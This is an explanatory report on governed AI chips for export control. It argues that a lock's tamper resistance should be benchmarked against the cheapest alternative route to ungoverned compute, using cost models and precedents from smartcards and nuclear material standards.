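# The cheapest alternative route to ungoverned compute as the benchmark for tamper resistance in AI chips

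## What is a governed AI chip, and who would want to break one?

A governed AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models that has a built-in mechanism to limit, meter or report its use. The idea grew out of export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, and engineers and policy researchers have proposed building part of the enforcement into the hardware so that the rules can still be enforced after a chip is sold. Ungoverned compute is computing power constrained by neither such a mechanism nor the rule behind it.

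### Why chips, and why control weakens after the sale

Building a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and can cross borders undetected, while chips are physical objects made by a few suppliers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands is a main supplier of the manufacturing equipment. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would affect little of the rest of the chip industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs use enough electricity to be detected, that sellers can refuse a buyer, and that the number of operations in a run gives a rough measure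 of the resulting model's capability.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, already requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is set in "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has almost ten times the threshold performance, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The US government still allows the H200, a close relative of the H100, into China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales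 to China*.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that chips sent there will be sent on elsewhere. American-owned companies are exempt. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, at one site or across linked sites. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

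On paper, these rules apply for a chip's whole life. The November rule covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original export. But it is hard to find out when a chip has been resold or put to a new use. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American firms design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them, out of easy reach of US law enforcement. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each handover is a chance to divert it. BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional checks overseas. It has caught some smuggling rings this way, but hundreds of thousands of chips have got past it. According to Ansari,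 export controls depend on verifying who uses a chip after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

### Four kinds of mechanism

One way to govern a chip is to require an operating licence that expires. The fullest early design is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A small security module on the chip checks for a licence key specific to that chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews at intervals. The module stops the chip from working if the key lapses or if the chip's firmware (its low-level built-in software) is out of date. A regulator who learns that a chip has gone to the wrong owner can then decline to renew the key. Some commercial hardware already works this way, and CNAS suggested that a firmware update could bring an early version to AI chips then on sale. A hardened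 version for AI chips remains a proposal. Ansari places enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms surveyed.

*Usage metering* counts the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator can check a reported total or impose a cap. Ansari describes three ways to build a meter. The cheapest adapts the performance counters already in H100s, but these were designed for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. The second spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that runs down with use. Ten thousand blocks of under 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100. Having many blocks provides redundancy, but no single protective boundary encloses them. The third puts one supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that passes in and out of the AI chip.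 This design is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. Ansari rates metering as "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

*Location checks* are the furthest along. In the ping-based version, trusted servers at known places exchange signals with a chip and time the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance to the chip. Other versions use satellite positioning or infer the location from the networks the chip connects to. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would become compulsory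 for "neoclouds" (newer cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines this to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits would count, so the Act could take full effect without adding new circuits to chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor,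 told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip bills for the annual defence package on 3 December. According to Faisal, this was the last approval the Chip Security Act and two companion bills needed to join the package. None of the three is law yet.

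*Reports on workloads* let an outsider check a user's claims about what a chip has been doing, such as the amount of compute in a training run or the dataset behind it, without seeing the user's code or data. They usually rely on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that can show what software is running inside it. Google routinely uses the basic technique to check remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. O'Gara and colleagues would extend it to the links between chips, since encrypted connections could show how many chips are working together and, if a rule required it, limit the number. A cruder method, which needs nothing new on the chip, is for cloud providers to monitor power draw, network traffic and memory use. Classifiers trained on such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari considers this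 method deployable now with cooperative providers, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model is still at the research stage.

The mechanisms in use today depend on a willing customer, while those meant for an unwilling customer are still designs. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make those designs ready for use, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. On those figures, work begun now would give broad coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

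### Tampering and the people who would do it

A governed chip has to resist its own owner, who can work on it in a laboratory for as long as necessary, whereas most commercial security protects the owner from outsiders. The iPhone's block on unauthorised applications is one everyday precedent, but CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

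Tamper resistance is the amount of money, time and skill needed to defeat a chip's governance mechanism. Hardening is spending by the defender to increase it. Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find, such as a broken seal that no one can restore. Tamper response means that the chip is disabled when its sensors detect an attack, perhaps by erasing the keys it needs to run. Tamper evidence is only as useful as the inspections that check for it. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act does not require its "periodic" audits to be unannounced, which would give an owner time to move incriminating hardware off-site. Tamper response works even where inspectors never go, but a false alarm would destroy an honest customer's property.

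Which of these protections a chip needs depends on its owner. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner has little to gain from cheating, and ordinary commercial security may be enough. An example is a domestic cloud company that reports its customers' large training runs. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner would cheat if it could do so unnoticed, but getting caught could mean losing its licence, its reputation or its next shipment of chips. Tamper evidence suits this case, and CNAS thinks it could be sufficient where occasional physical inspection is possible. An openly adversarial owner, such as someone holding smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors, doesn't care about being caught, so only tamper resistance and response offer protection.

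CNAS uses "adversary", without moral judgment, for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, including an ordinary company that finds a regulation inconvenient. Three kinds of attacker cover most of the range.

The smallest potential attacker is a firm that needs about 1,000 chips, enough to adapt an existing model and offer it to customers. It can hire specialists but has no chip laboratory, and it will compare prices. A thousand H100s would put it just above the threshold in the November rule on renting.

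The next potential attacker is a leading AI laboratory that needs about 100,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues give that as a typical scale for frontier training by developers who each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Such a laboratory is far harder to hide than the small firm. But if finding a way past the mechanism is a one-off research cost and the result works on every chip of the same model, the laboratory pays a hundredth of what the small firm pays per chip.

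The last attacker is a state, which may want compute for its military, its intelligence services or its companies. It has laboratories, patience and legal authority over its own territory, and it may care more about speed or secrecy than about price.

### Counting compute in one unit

The compute these attackers want comes from many makes of chip. A common unit for comparing them is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would have the same peak processing rate on 8-bit numbers. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026. The laboratory's 100,000 chips are about one part in 150 of that total, and the firm's 1,000 are about one part in 15,000.

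The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it omits memory, networking and software. Memory is the largest omission, because a chip that cannot fetch data fast enough sits idle however fast it calculates. The H100 and the H200 count as equal because they have the same processing rate, yet the H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI chips need) where the H100 has five of an older type, and IFP rates the H200 superior for running models. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls a count of operations "only half the story" when comparing Chinese and Western hardware. Networking matters too, since thousands of chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that adds memory and communication between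 chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for running models grew by that much over a period in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. The unit also ignores the labour of adapting software, though code written for Nvidia's chips often needs months of rework before it runs well on another maker's. A price per H100-equivalent will therefore make any chip with weak memory, slow links or immature software look like better value than it is.

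### Strong enough compared with what?

Advice on how strong the mechanism should be varies. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against skilled and well-funded attackers, potentially including states. Ansari argues for tamper evidence on the model of nuclear inspections and regards absolute tamper-proofing as the wrong standard. CNAS would require more protection in some settings than in others. But the firm, the laboratory and the state want what the chips can do, and they can also look for it in smuggled chips without locks, in rented machines abroad or in Chinese hardware. Once breaking the lock costs an attacker more than the cheapest of these alternatives, a stronger lock changes nothing for that attacker. A designer therefore has to compare a governed chip with those alternatives to judge whether it is strong enough.

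## Why compare tamper resistance with the next-best route?

Someone who wants ungoverned compute can get hold of a governed chip and defeat its lock. That takes two steps, and the attacker pays for both. The landed cost (L) is what an unauthorised user pays to have a governed chip in hand, before any tampering. The tampering cost (T) is the further cost per working chip of defeating the mechanism, including equipment, specialists and ruined chips. The attacker can also ignore governed chips and get the same computing power some other way. The alternative cost (A) is the price of equivalent compute by the cheapest such route. Either option will do, so a well-informed attacker takes the cheaper one:

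attacker's cost = min(L + T, A)

Hardening raises T but does not change L or A. Each dollar added to T costs the attacker a dollar until L + T reaches A. Beyond that point the attacker switches to the other route, and further hardening adds nothing to the attacker's costs. The hardening ceiling is A − L, the value of T at which the attacker switches.

### An example with invented prices

Suppose, using invented prices, that a governed chip costs an unauthorised buyer $45,000, its lock costs $5,000 to defeat, and the cheapest alternative costs $60,000 per equivalent chip. The ceiling on what the buyer would pay to defeat the lock is $60,000 − $45,000 = $15,000.

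| Tampering cost (T) | Governed chip, lock defeated (L + T) | Cheapest alternative (A) | Attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (no lock) | $45,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| $15,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $145,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

For a firm that needs 1,000 chips, raising the cost of tampering per chip (T) from $5,000 to $15,000 raises the total bill from $50 million to $60 million. Raising T further, to $100,000, leaves the bill at $60 million because the firm switches to the next-best route.

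The ceiling can also be negative. If the alternative cost only $40,000, this firm would not want a governed chip even without a lock, so the lock would not be the reason if the firm failed to get its compute.

Whether the firm goes ahead depends on what the compute is worth to it. If an equivalent chip is worth $55,000 to the firm, it will buy and break governed chips when T is $5,000 but give up when T is $15,000. If a chip is worth $70,000, the firm gets its compute in both cases, and stronger tamper resistance only makes it pay more. Hardening up to the ceiling therefore stops some attackers and makes others pay more. Hardening past the ceiling has neither effect unless something also makes the other routes more expensive.

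### Where the idea comes from

Computer-security engineers took an early version of this reasoning from physical security. By the 1970s they were using the term "work factor" for the effort needed to get round a mechanism, which a designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possible values. That may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second will exhaust them in under half a second. Engineers compared the work factor with the attacker's resources, but not with the difficulty of other ways in. They also knew the measure's main weakness, which is that attackers often get in by finding a mistake in how the mechanism was built, and nobody can predict how long that search will take.

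Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, reviewed attacks on smartcards and other security chips and concluded that trusting tamper resistance is problematic. They sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, but thought the critical question was whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. Their example was a security module that banks used to check customers' PINs. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits, but the banks didn't regard this as a problem because they kept the module under observation in a computer room and controlled the visits closely. This supervision made a modest device strong enough. The holder of a smuggled AI chip is unsupervised and can buy several more chips to practise on.

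*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) provides the arithmetic for this comparison. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. If several steps are all necessary, their costs add up. If any one of several methods will do, the cost is that of the cheapest. An attacker who wants ungoverned compute can get a governed chip and defeat its lock, or use another method, such as smuggling an unlocked chip or renting one abroad. Under Schneier's rules, the cost is min(L + T, A), where L is the cost of getting the governed chip, T is the cost of defeating its lock, and A is the cost of the cheapest alternative.

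Schneier's example is a safe. The cheapest way to open it without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead, so the last $20,000 of resistance to bribery has no effect. Schneier made the same point about PGP, an email encryption program. Users worried about the length of its keys, but Schneier compared doubling the length to planting "an enormous stake into the ground" and hoping the enemy would run into it. It was much easier to put a program on the victim's computer secretly than to break the encryption.

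The closest precedent for an official standard that sets a ceiling on protection comes from nuclear disarmament. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had to decide how difficult their surplus weapons plutonium should be to reuse. In 1994 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed the "spent-fuel standard": the surplus should become roughly as hard to use in weapons as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian reactors. The committee expected the world to hold more than 1,000 tons of this civilian plutonium in the following decades. *Clarifying the Spent-Fuel Standard*, a chapter of an Academies report from 2000, calls the standard "a ceiling as well as a floor". Surplus plutonium that fell short of the standard would be an easier source than civilian fuel. Exceeding the standard would take extra time and money but do little to reduce the overall risk, and the delay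 would add to the risk.

According to the chapter, making the surplus much harder to use than spent fuel would be worthwhile only if society were prepared to do the same for the civilian stock. For chips, similarly, the ceiling rises when the alternative becomes more expensive. The panel did not think that material at the ceiling was safe, so it wanted guards, vaults and eventually a monitored repository for both spent fuel and the surplus. The ceiling applied only to protection built into the material itself, just as the hardening ceiling applies only to the lock on the chip.

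Applying the standard took judgement. The panel accepted logs of radioactive glass as equivalent to fuel assemblies even though the logs' radiation barrier was about three times weaker, partly because each log was about three times as heavy and so harder to steal. Critics asked for more precision. Comparing a smuggled Nvidia chip with a Chinese one involves similar trade-offs, and a rough comparison may again be the best available.

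### What writers on AI chips compare the lock with

Nobody writing about governed AI chips appears to have stated the rule in this form, though several works come close, each with a different benchmark.

Ansari comes nearest to this comparison, saying that for companies and well-funded non-state groups, tamper resistance should "make circumvention more expensive than compliance". This works well for owners who can comply. A cloud company that could satisfy the regulator by filing reports will do so if that is cheaper than breaking its chips, so tamper resistance need only make breaking them more expensive than filing. But an embargoed company cannot get a licence at any price, so it has no cost of compliance to consider. It will instead compare the cost of breaking a chip with the cost of smuggling or renting one. Compliance is therefore best treated as one more route, available only to some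 attackers.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares hardware governance with having none. Its test is whether the system "meaningfully raises the cost and complexity of evasion" relative to that baseline, and it accepts that no mechanism is invulnerable. With the invented prices, the baseline is $45,000. Locks that cost $5,000, $15,000 and $100,000 to tamper with all pass the test, but the $100,000 lock raises the cost of evasion by the same amount as the $15,000 one. The test therefore shows that a lock is worth having, but not when to stop strengthening it.

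Other designers start from the attacker's budget, as in the work factor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the design with thousands of small security blocks spread across a chip. It is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and the main threat is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and strong hardware skills. Spread over 10,000 chips, $1 billion is $100,000 a chip, the last row of the table and far above the invented ceiling. Spread over 100,000 chips, it is $10,000 a chip, which is below the ceiling. So a lock that could just withstand this project might be needlessly strong or too weak, depending on how many chips the project wants and what it would pay elsewhere. The budget alone doesn't determine how strong the lock should be, because the attacker can spend it on any route.

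*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), an earlier paper by the same author, has the more open-ended aim of making unauthorised use "as difficult as possible" with a design that chipmakers could deploy in a year. In practice, the priority is to stop attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. The design accepts some exposure to physical attack in return for speed, with a stronger hardware version to follow in two to four years. The ceiling is a reason to take that trade seriously, because with the invented prices even a $5,000 lock adds $5,000 to an attacker's cost for every chip while engineers work on a better one.

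### The case for a lock that can withstand a state

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set the most demanding standard in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They want their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, to withstand tampering even by states. FlexHEG seals a supervising processor in an enclosure with the AI chip, and this processor could enforce many rules besides a cap on usage. If sensors detect tampering, the system permanently disables the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. O'Gara and colleagues set a standard almost as demanding.

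FlexHEG is meant for international agreements between governments that do not trust each other and have no neutral third party to check compliance. Each government would need to know that its rival could not cheat, and that nobody could turn the mechanism into a back door to spy on its chips or shut them down. Petrie and colleagues add that AI may become so powerful that a single violation could do irreparable damage or leave nobody able to punish the violator. Catching the violation afterwards would then be too late. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a shorter memo on the same design, says that governments' ability to impose safety rules depends on assurance that "no credible efforts" could flout them.

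The ceiling is a partial reply to this argument. A government that wants to carry out a forbidden training run can try to break its declared chips, or it can use chips that it never declared. If undeclared chips are cheaper, making the declared ones secure against states will not prevent the run. The severity of the harm is a reason to spend more on prevention overall, including on finding undeclared chips, but spending more on tamper resistance is not effective once breaking declared chips is no longer the cheapest route.

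Back doors need a separate standard, because buying smuggled chips doesn't help a spy agency see what a rival is computing. The agency has to compromise the rival's chips or find another way into the same data centre. The standard for protecting an honest owner should therefore depend on the value of the owner's secrets and the other ways of stealing them. For this reason, a treaty might need a very strong mechanism even where little hardening against unauthorised compute is justified.

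Ansari would require less tamper resistance against states. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and sees a more serious threat in a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore prefers tamper evidence, which inspectors could look for by examining chips or checking them against a registry. Tamper evidence does little about smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors. Nonproliferation proposals aimed at terrorists rely even less on the chip itself, using location features alongside shipment monitoring and inventories to help track where chips are.

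It is also unclear whether engineers can meet the higher standard at an acceptable price. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of FlexHEG was feasible, but uncertain how secure it could be without making the chips much worse value. They planned a proof of concept for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor, and did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. They expected the level of security achieved to determine where the chips could be used. CNAS similarly holds that different settings need different protection. This leaves room for a version that is not secure against states, wherever cheaper routes to compute remain open.

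### Will a state pay anything?

A common objection to pricing these routes is that a state which regards AI as vital to its security will pay whatever it takes. This may well be true, and if so, no realistic price will make such a state give up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Raising the cost changes the decisions of actors for whom the two are close, which excludes a state that would pay ten times the going price.

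A state willing to pay $500,000 for a chip still has no reason to pay $145,000 when $60,000 buys the same thing. How much it values compute determines whether it acquires any, but it will still choose the cheapest route. That comparison may have to include delay. If the alternative takes a year longer to arrive and the state would pay $30,000 per chip to avoid the wait, the alternative's hypothetical price is effectively $90,000, and the most the state will pay to break a chip's lock is $45,000. The risk of being caught can similarly change the ranking of routes. Even with these adjustments, the state is still comparing routes, so there is a limit to what it will pay to break a lock.

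The objection is stronger when the cheap route can't supply enough chips. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the state wants 100,000 chips, but the cheap route can supply the equivalent of only 20,000 at $60,000 each, and the next alternative costs $110,000 per chip. If the lock costs $15,000 per chip to defeat, the state can fill the gap with broken governed chips at $60,000 each and pay $6 billion in total. If the lock costs $100,000 to defeat, the state buys the first 20,000 at $60,000 and the other 80,000 at $110,000, for $10 billion. Hardening that made no difference to the firm therefore costs the state an extra $4 billion. The ceiling for those 80,000 chips is $110,000 − $45,000 = $65,000, because the alternative to breaking them now costs $110,000.

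A state that valued each chip at $100,000 would stop after the first 20,000, so the strong lock would have kept it from getting the other 80,000 it wanted. A state willing to pay any price would buy all 100,000. If every alternative ran out, that state would turn to the governed chips however much it cost to break the lock, and only a lock it was technically unable to break would stop it. The FlexHEG standard makes most sense when a state is this determined and has no other source of compute.

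*The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that chips without governance mechanisms will stay in use for a substantial period even if every new chip has one. It argues that governance can still work by covering new compute as it enters the market, so that the ungoverned share falls over time. The existing stock may be a plentiful alternative for years for a buyer of 1,000 chips, though a buyer of 100,000 would feel the shortage much sooner. The level of tamper resistance beyond which attackers would switch to ungoverned chips therefore depends on how many chips they want as well as on the price, so it differs between kinds of attacker.

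### What the rule takes for granted

The formula treats chips from different routes as interchangeable, but they seldom are, so A has to be adjusted for the differences. If a foreign chip with the same nominal processing rate costs $40,000 but does only two-thirds as much useful work, the price per equivalent chip is $60,000. A should also account for the months spent rewriting software. An analyst who leaves these things out will set both A and the ceiling too low, and so recommend too little tamper resistance.

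The formula also assumes that the attacker wants only compute. A company that has promised its regulator not to exceed a training limit may want both extra compute and a clean record. Smuggled chips provide the compute but put the record at risk, while a secretly falsified meter would give the company both. Such a company might therefore pay more than A − L to defeat the lock on chips it already owns.

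The lock may also change prices. A smuggler who charges $45,000 for governed chips might cut the price once breaking them becomes more expensive. If the smuggler could go as low as $35,000, again an invented figure, T would have to reach $25,000 to make governed chips no cheaper for the attacker than the alternative. Attackers who turn away from governed chips will also compete for the alternatives, which may push A up. Both effects raise the ceiling, so a calculation from today's prices will probably underestimate it somewhat.

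The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the designer knows T. There is no list price for defeating a chip's protections, and their designers may be badly wrong about how strong they are. Anderson and Kuhn reported that a chip described by a government signals agency as "the most secure processor generally available" was vulnerable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as open questions how secure existing tamper-evidence and tamper-response methods are and how to reconcile them with the performance of high-end AI chips. To learn more, CNAS suggested a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security hardware of AI chips already on sale. A quick win would put an upper limit on the cost of the attack, though an unclaimed prize would be only weak evidence that the hardware is strong.

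Too much tamper resistance and too little have different consequences. If a designer aims for an attack cost of $15,000 a chip and achieves $50,000, the defender has wasted money. If someone instead finds a $500 method, the hypothetical attacker pays $45,500 a chip, hardly more than with no lock. Uncertainty about T is therefore a reason to aim somewhat above the estimated ceiling, by a margin that depends on how well anyone can estimate the cost of an attack.

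## What does it cost to defeat the chip itself?

The tampering cost T has so far been a single figure per chip. In practice, an attacker pays for research before breaking the first chip, pays again to break each chip, and ruins some chips in the process. Only some of these costs fall per chip as the attacker breaks more chips, so an analyst has to separate them before comparing a broken chip with a smuggled or rented one.

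Let F be the one-off cost of developing a method, including specialists, equipment and chips to practise on. Let c be the cost of each attempt, and y the share of attempts that leave a working, unlocked chip. Assume that a failed attempt destroys the chip. To end up with N working chips, the attacker has to make N/y attempts, and therefore to buy N/y chips at the landed cost L. The total bill is:

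F + (N/y) × (c + L)

Dividing by N gives F/N + c/y + L/y per working chip. The attacker would have paid L for each working chip even without a lock, so subtracting L leaves the tampering cost:

T = F/N + c/y + L(1 − y)/y

The last term is the cost of ruined chips. At the invented landed cost of $45,000, an attacker who ruins one chip in four loses $45,000 × 0.25/0.75 = $15,000 per working chip. That equals the entire invented hardening ceiling of $15,000, before any spending on research or labour. On a $2 smartcard, the same failure rate would add only 67 cents per working card.

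The next table applies the formula to three kinds of attack. All its figures are invented.

| Attack | F | c | y | T for 1,000 chips | T for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable software flaw | $50 million | $0 | 100% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Device added to the circuit board | $1 million | $1,000 | 90% | $7,100 | $6,100 |
| Alterations inside the chip | $20 million | $20,000 | 50% | $105,000 | $85,200 |

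Using the software flaw is far too expensive for a firm that wants 1,000 chips, but almost free for a laboratory that wants 100,000. Altering the inside of each chip is too expensive for both, because most of the cost must be paid again for every chip.

### What a $1 billion project could afford

Suppose the secret project in Petrie's threat model spent its whole $1 billion on development. Under the invented ceiling of $15,000 per chip, it would break even at about 67,000 chips if attempts cost nothing and never failed. If one chip in ten were ruined, the losses would add $5,000 to T and raise the break-even point to 100,000 chips.

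However, 67,000 governed chips would cost another $3 billion at the invented price. If the project's entire budget is $1 billion, the project could buy about 16,700 equivalent chips through the alternative route at $60,000 each. The same number of governed chips would cost $750 million, leaving $250 million to break them. At these prices, a lock that costs more than $250 million to defeat is therefore strong enough against this project. For a laboratory that wants 100,000 chips, the threshold is 100,000 × $15,000 = $1.5 billion.

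Attackers can also share the development cost. In the 1990s, hackers broke the smartcards that satellite-television companies issued to subscribers and sold forged ones, openly in countries that had not yet outlawed the trade. Anderson notes in the textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) that a single break could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of clones. A firm that could not afford to spend $50 million finding a flaw in an AI chip might buy the finished method. If 50 firms with 1,000 chips each shared that cost, each would pay $1,000 a chip. N should therefore count all the chips on which anyone will use the method.

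### Why a reusable flaw is the worst case

When an attack works entirely in software, c is close to zero and the attacker ruins hardly any chips. The cost per chip is then roughly F/N, which falls with every chip unlocked. This is why Petrie prioritizes stopping such attacks in the firmware design.

Chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection stops an owner from reinstalling an older version after an update. But if a signed version has a flaw, a chip already running it can keep doing so indefinitely unless its owner installs the fix, and someone holding smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

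Stealing the key that a regulator uses to sign licences would have a similar effect, since the thief could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate in signing, which raises F, and using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits N. If a theft cost a hypothetical $50 million and unlocked only one batch of 10,000 chips, the cost would be $5,000 per chip, however many chips were in use worldwide.

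A physical attack can also become reusable if it extracts a secret that works on other devices. Pay-television cards often shared one secret key, so a single break was very valuable, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account. Petrie's main design avoids the problem by storing no secret on the chip, which holds a public key that can check a licence but cannot create one.

Strong hardware does not rule out a cheap software attack. The IBM 4758, a security module that banks used in the early 2000s, was the first commercial product to reach the highest level of the US government's tamper-resistance standard. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it and never found a way through the hardware, but they found that a programmer with access to the host computer could make the banking software leak PINs or keys by sending a series of legitimate commands. *Insecure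 Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

### How a design makes each chip expensive to break

A secure enclosure forces the attacker to work slowly around its sensors, which raises c. If the enclosure also disables the chip when it senses a breach, a mistake can ruin the chip, which lowers y. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes sensors that detect changes in a conductive mesh around the chip, backed up by detectors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature. With several independent sensors, disabling one would not be enough to defeat the enclosure.

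An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design than one fitted to each chip, but an attacker who defeats it once frees every chip inside. If opening a rack of 72 chips cost a hypothetical $100,000, that would be about $1,400 a chip. Small enclosures have to cope with heat, since a current AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts and the cooling has to pass through or around the protective layer. Sensors also cause false alarms. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. This is a known risk with devices that self-destruct in the cold, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C.

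Each of Petrie's thousands of small security blocks controls some minor but essential operation, such as routing data, and stops it when the block's usage allowance runs out. An attacker has to disable most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Each block uses under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's die.

The number of blocks strongly affects y. Suppose that an attacker has to alter all 10,000, that each alteration succeeds 99.9% of the time, and that any failure ruins the chip. The chance that a chip survives is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. At the invented landed cost, the attacker would ruin almost $1 billion worth of chips for each working one. If each alteration succeeded 99.99% of the time, 37% of chips would survive and the loss per working chip would fall to $77,000. At 99.999%, the loss would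 be $4,700. The protection therefore depends heavily on how precise the attacker's tools are and on whether the chip can keep working with a few faults.

Time is a separate obstacle. Anderson says that renting a focused ion beam workstation, a tool for altering circuits, costs about $100 an hour. If each alteration took one minute, an invented and probably generous figure, 10,000 of them would take 167 hours and cost $16,700 per chip. Altering 100,000 chips this way would take about 1,900 machines running around the clock for a year. According to Petrie, most common machines of this kind are also too coarse for the small features of AI chips, so the work would need scarcer equipment. These estimates support Ansari's view that tampering with thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a state.

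But 10,000 copies of the same block can share a logical flaw, and an attack that used it to defeat one would defeat them all, returning c and y to their values for a software attack. Petrie therefore proposes putting several designs on the same chip, some without random numbers, some without public-key cryptography, and some without any cryptography. If the attacker has to defeat every type, the development costs add up. A workload that avoided all the blocks would still defeat every design, so Petrie wants auditors to check that every route through the chip passes through several blocks.

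### What it has cost to break comparable hardware

Smartcards have the longest record. In 2007 Anderson advised that breaking a good one could take a year and more than $1 million, with no certainty of success. By the 2020 edition, Anderson expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps to below $10,000. Laboratories in China were charging 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a circuit, or $30,000 for a typical card with 100,000 gates. Once an attacker understands one card, copying another of the same type costs only as much as reading its memory. *The role of cost in the integration of security features* (Anagnostopoulos, 2021), a student essay written in 2013–14, gives a range of €75,000 to €370,000, depending on how deeply the attacker must penetrate the chip.

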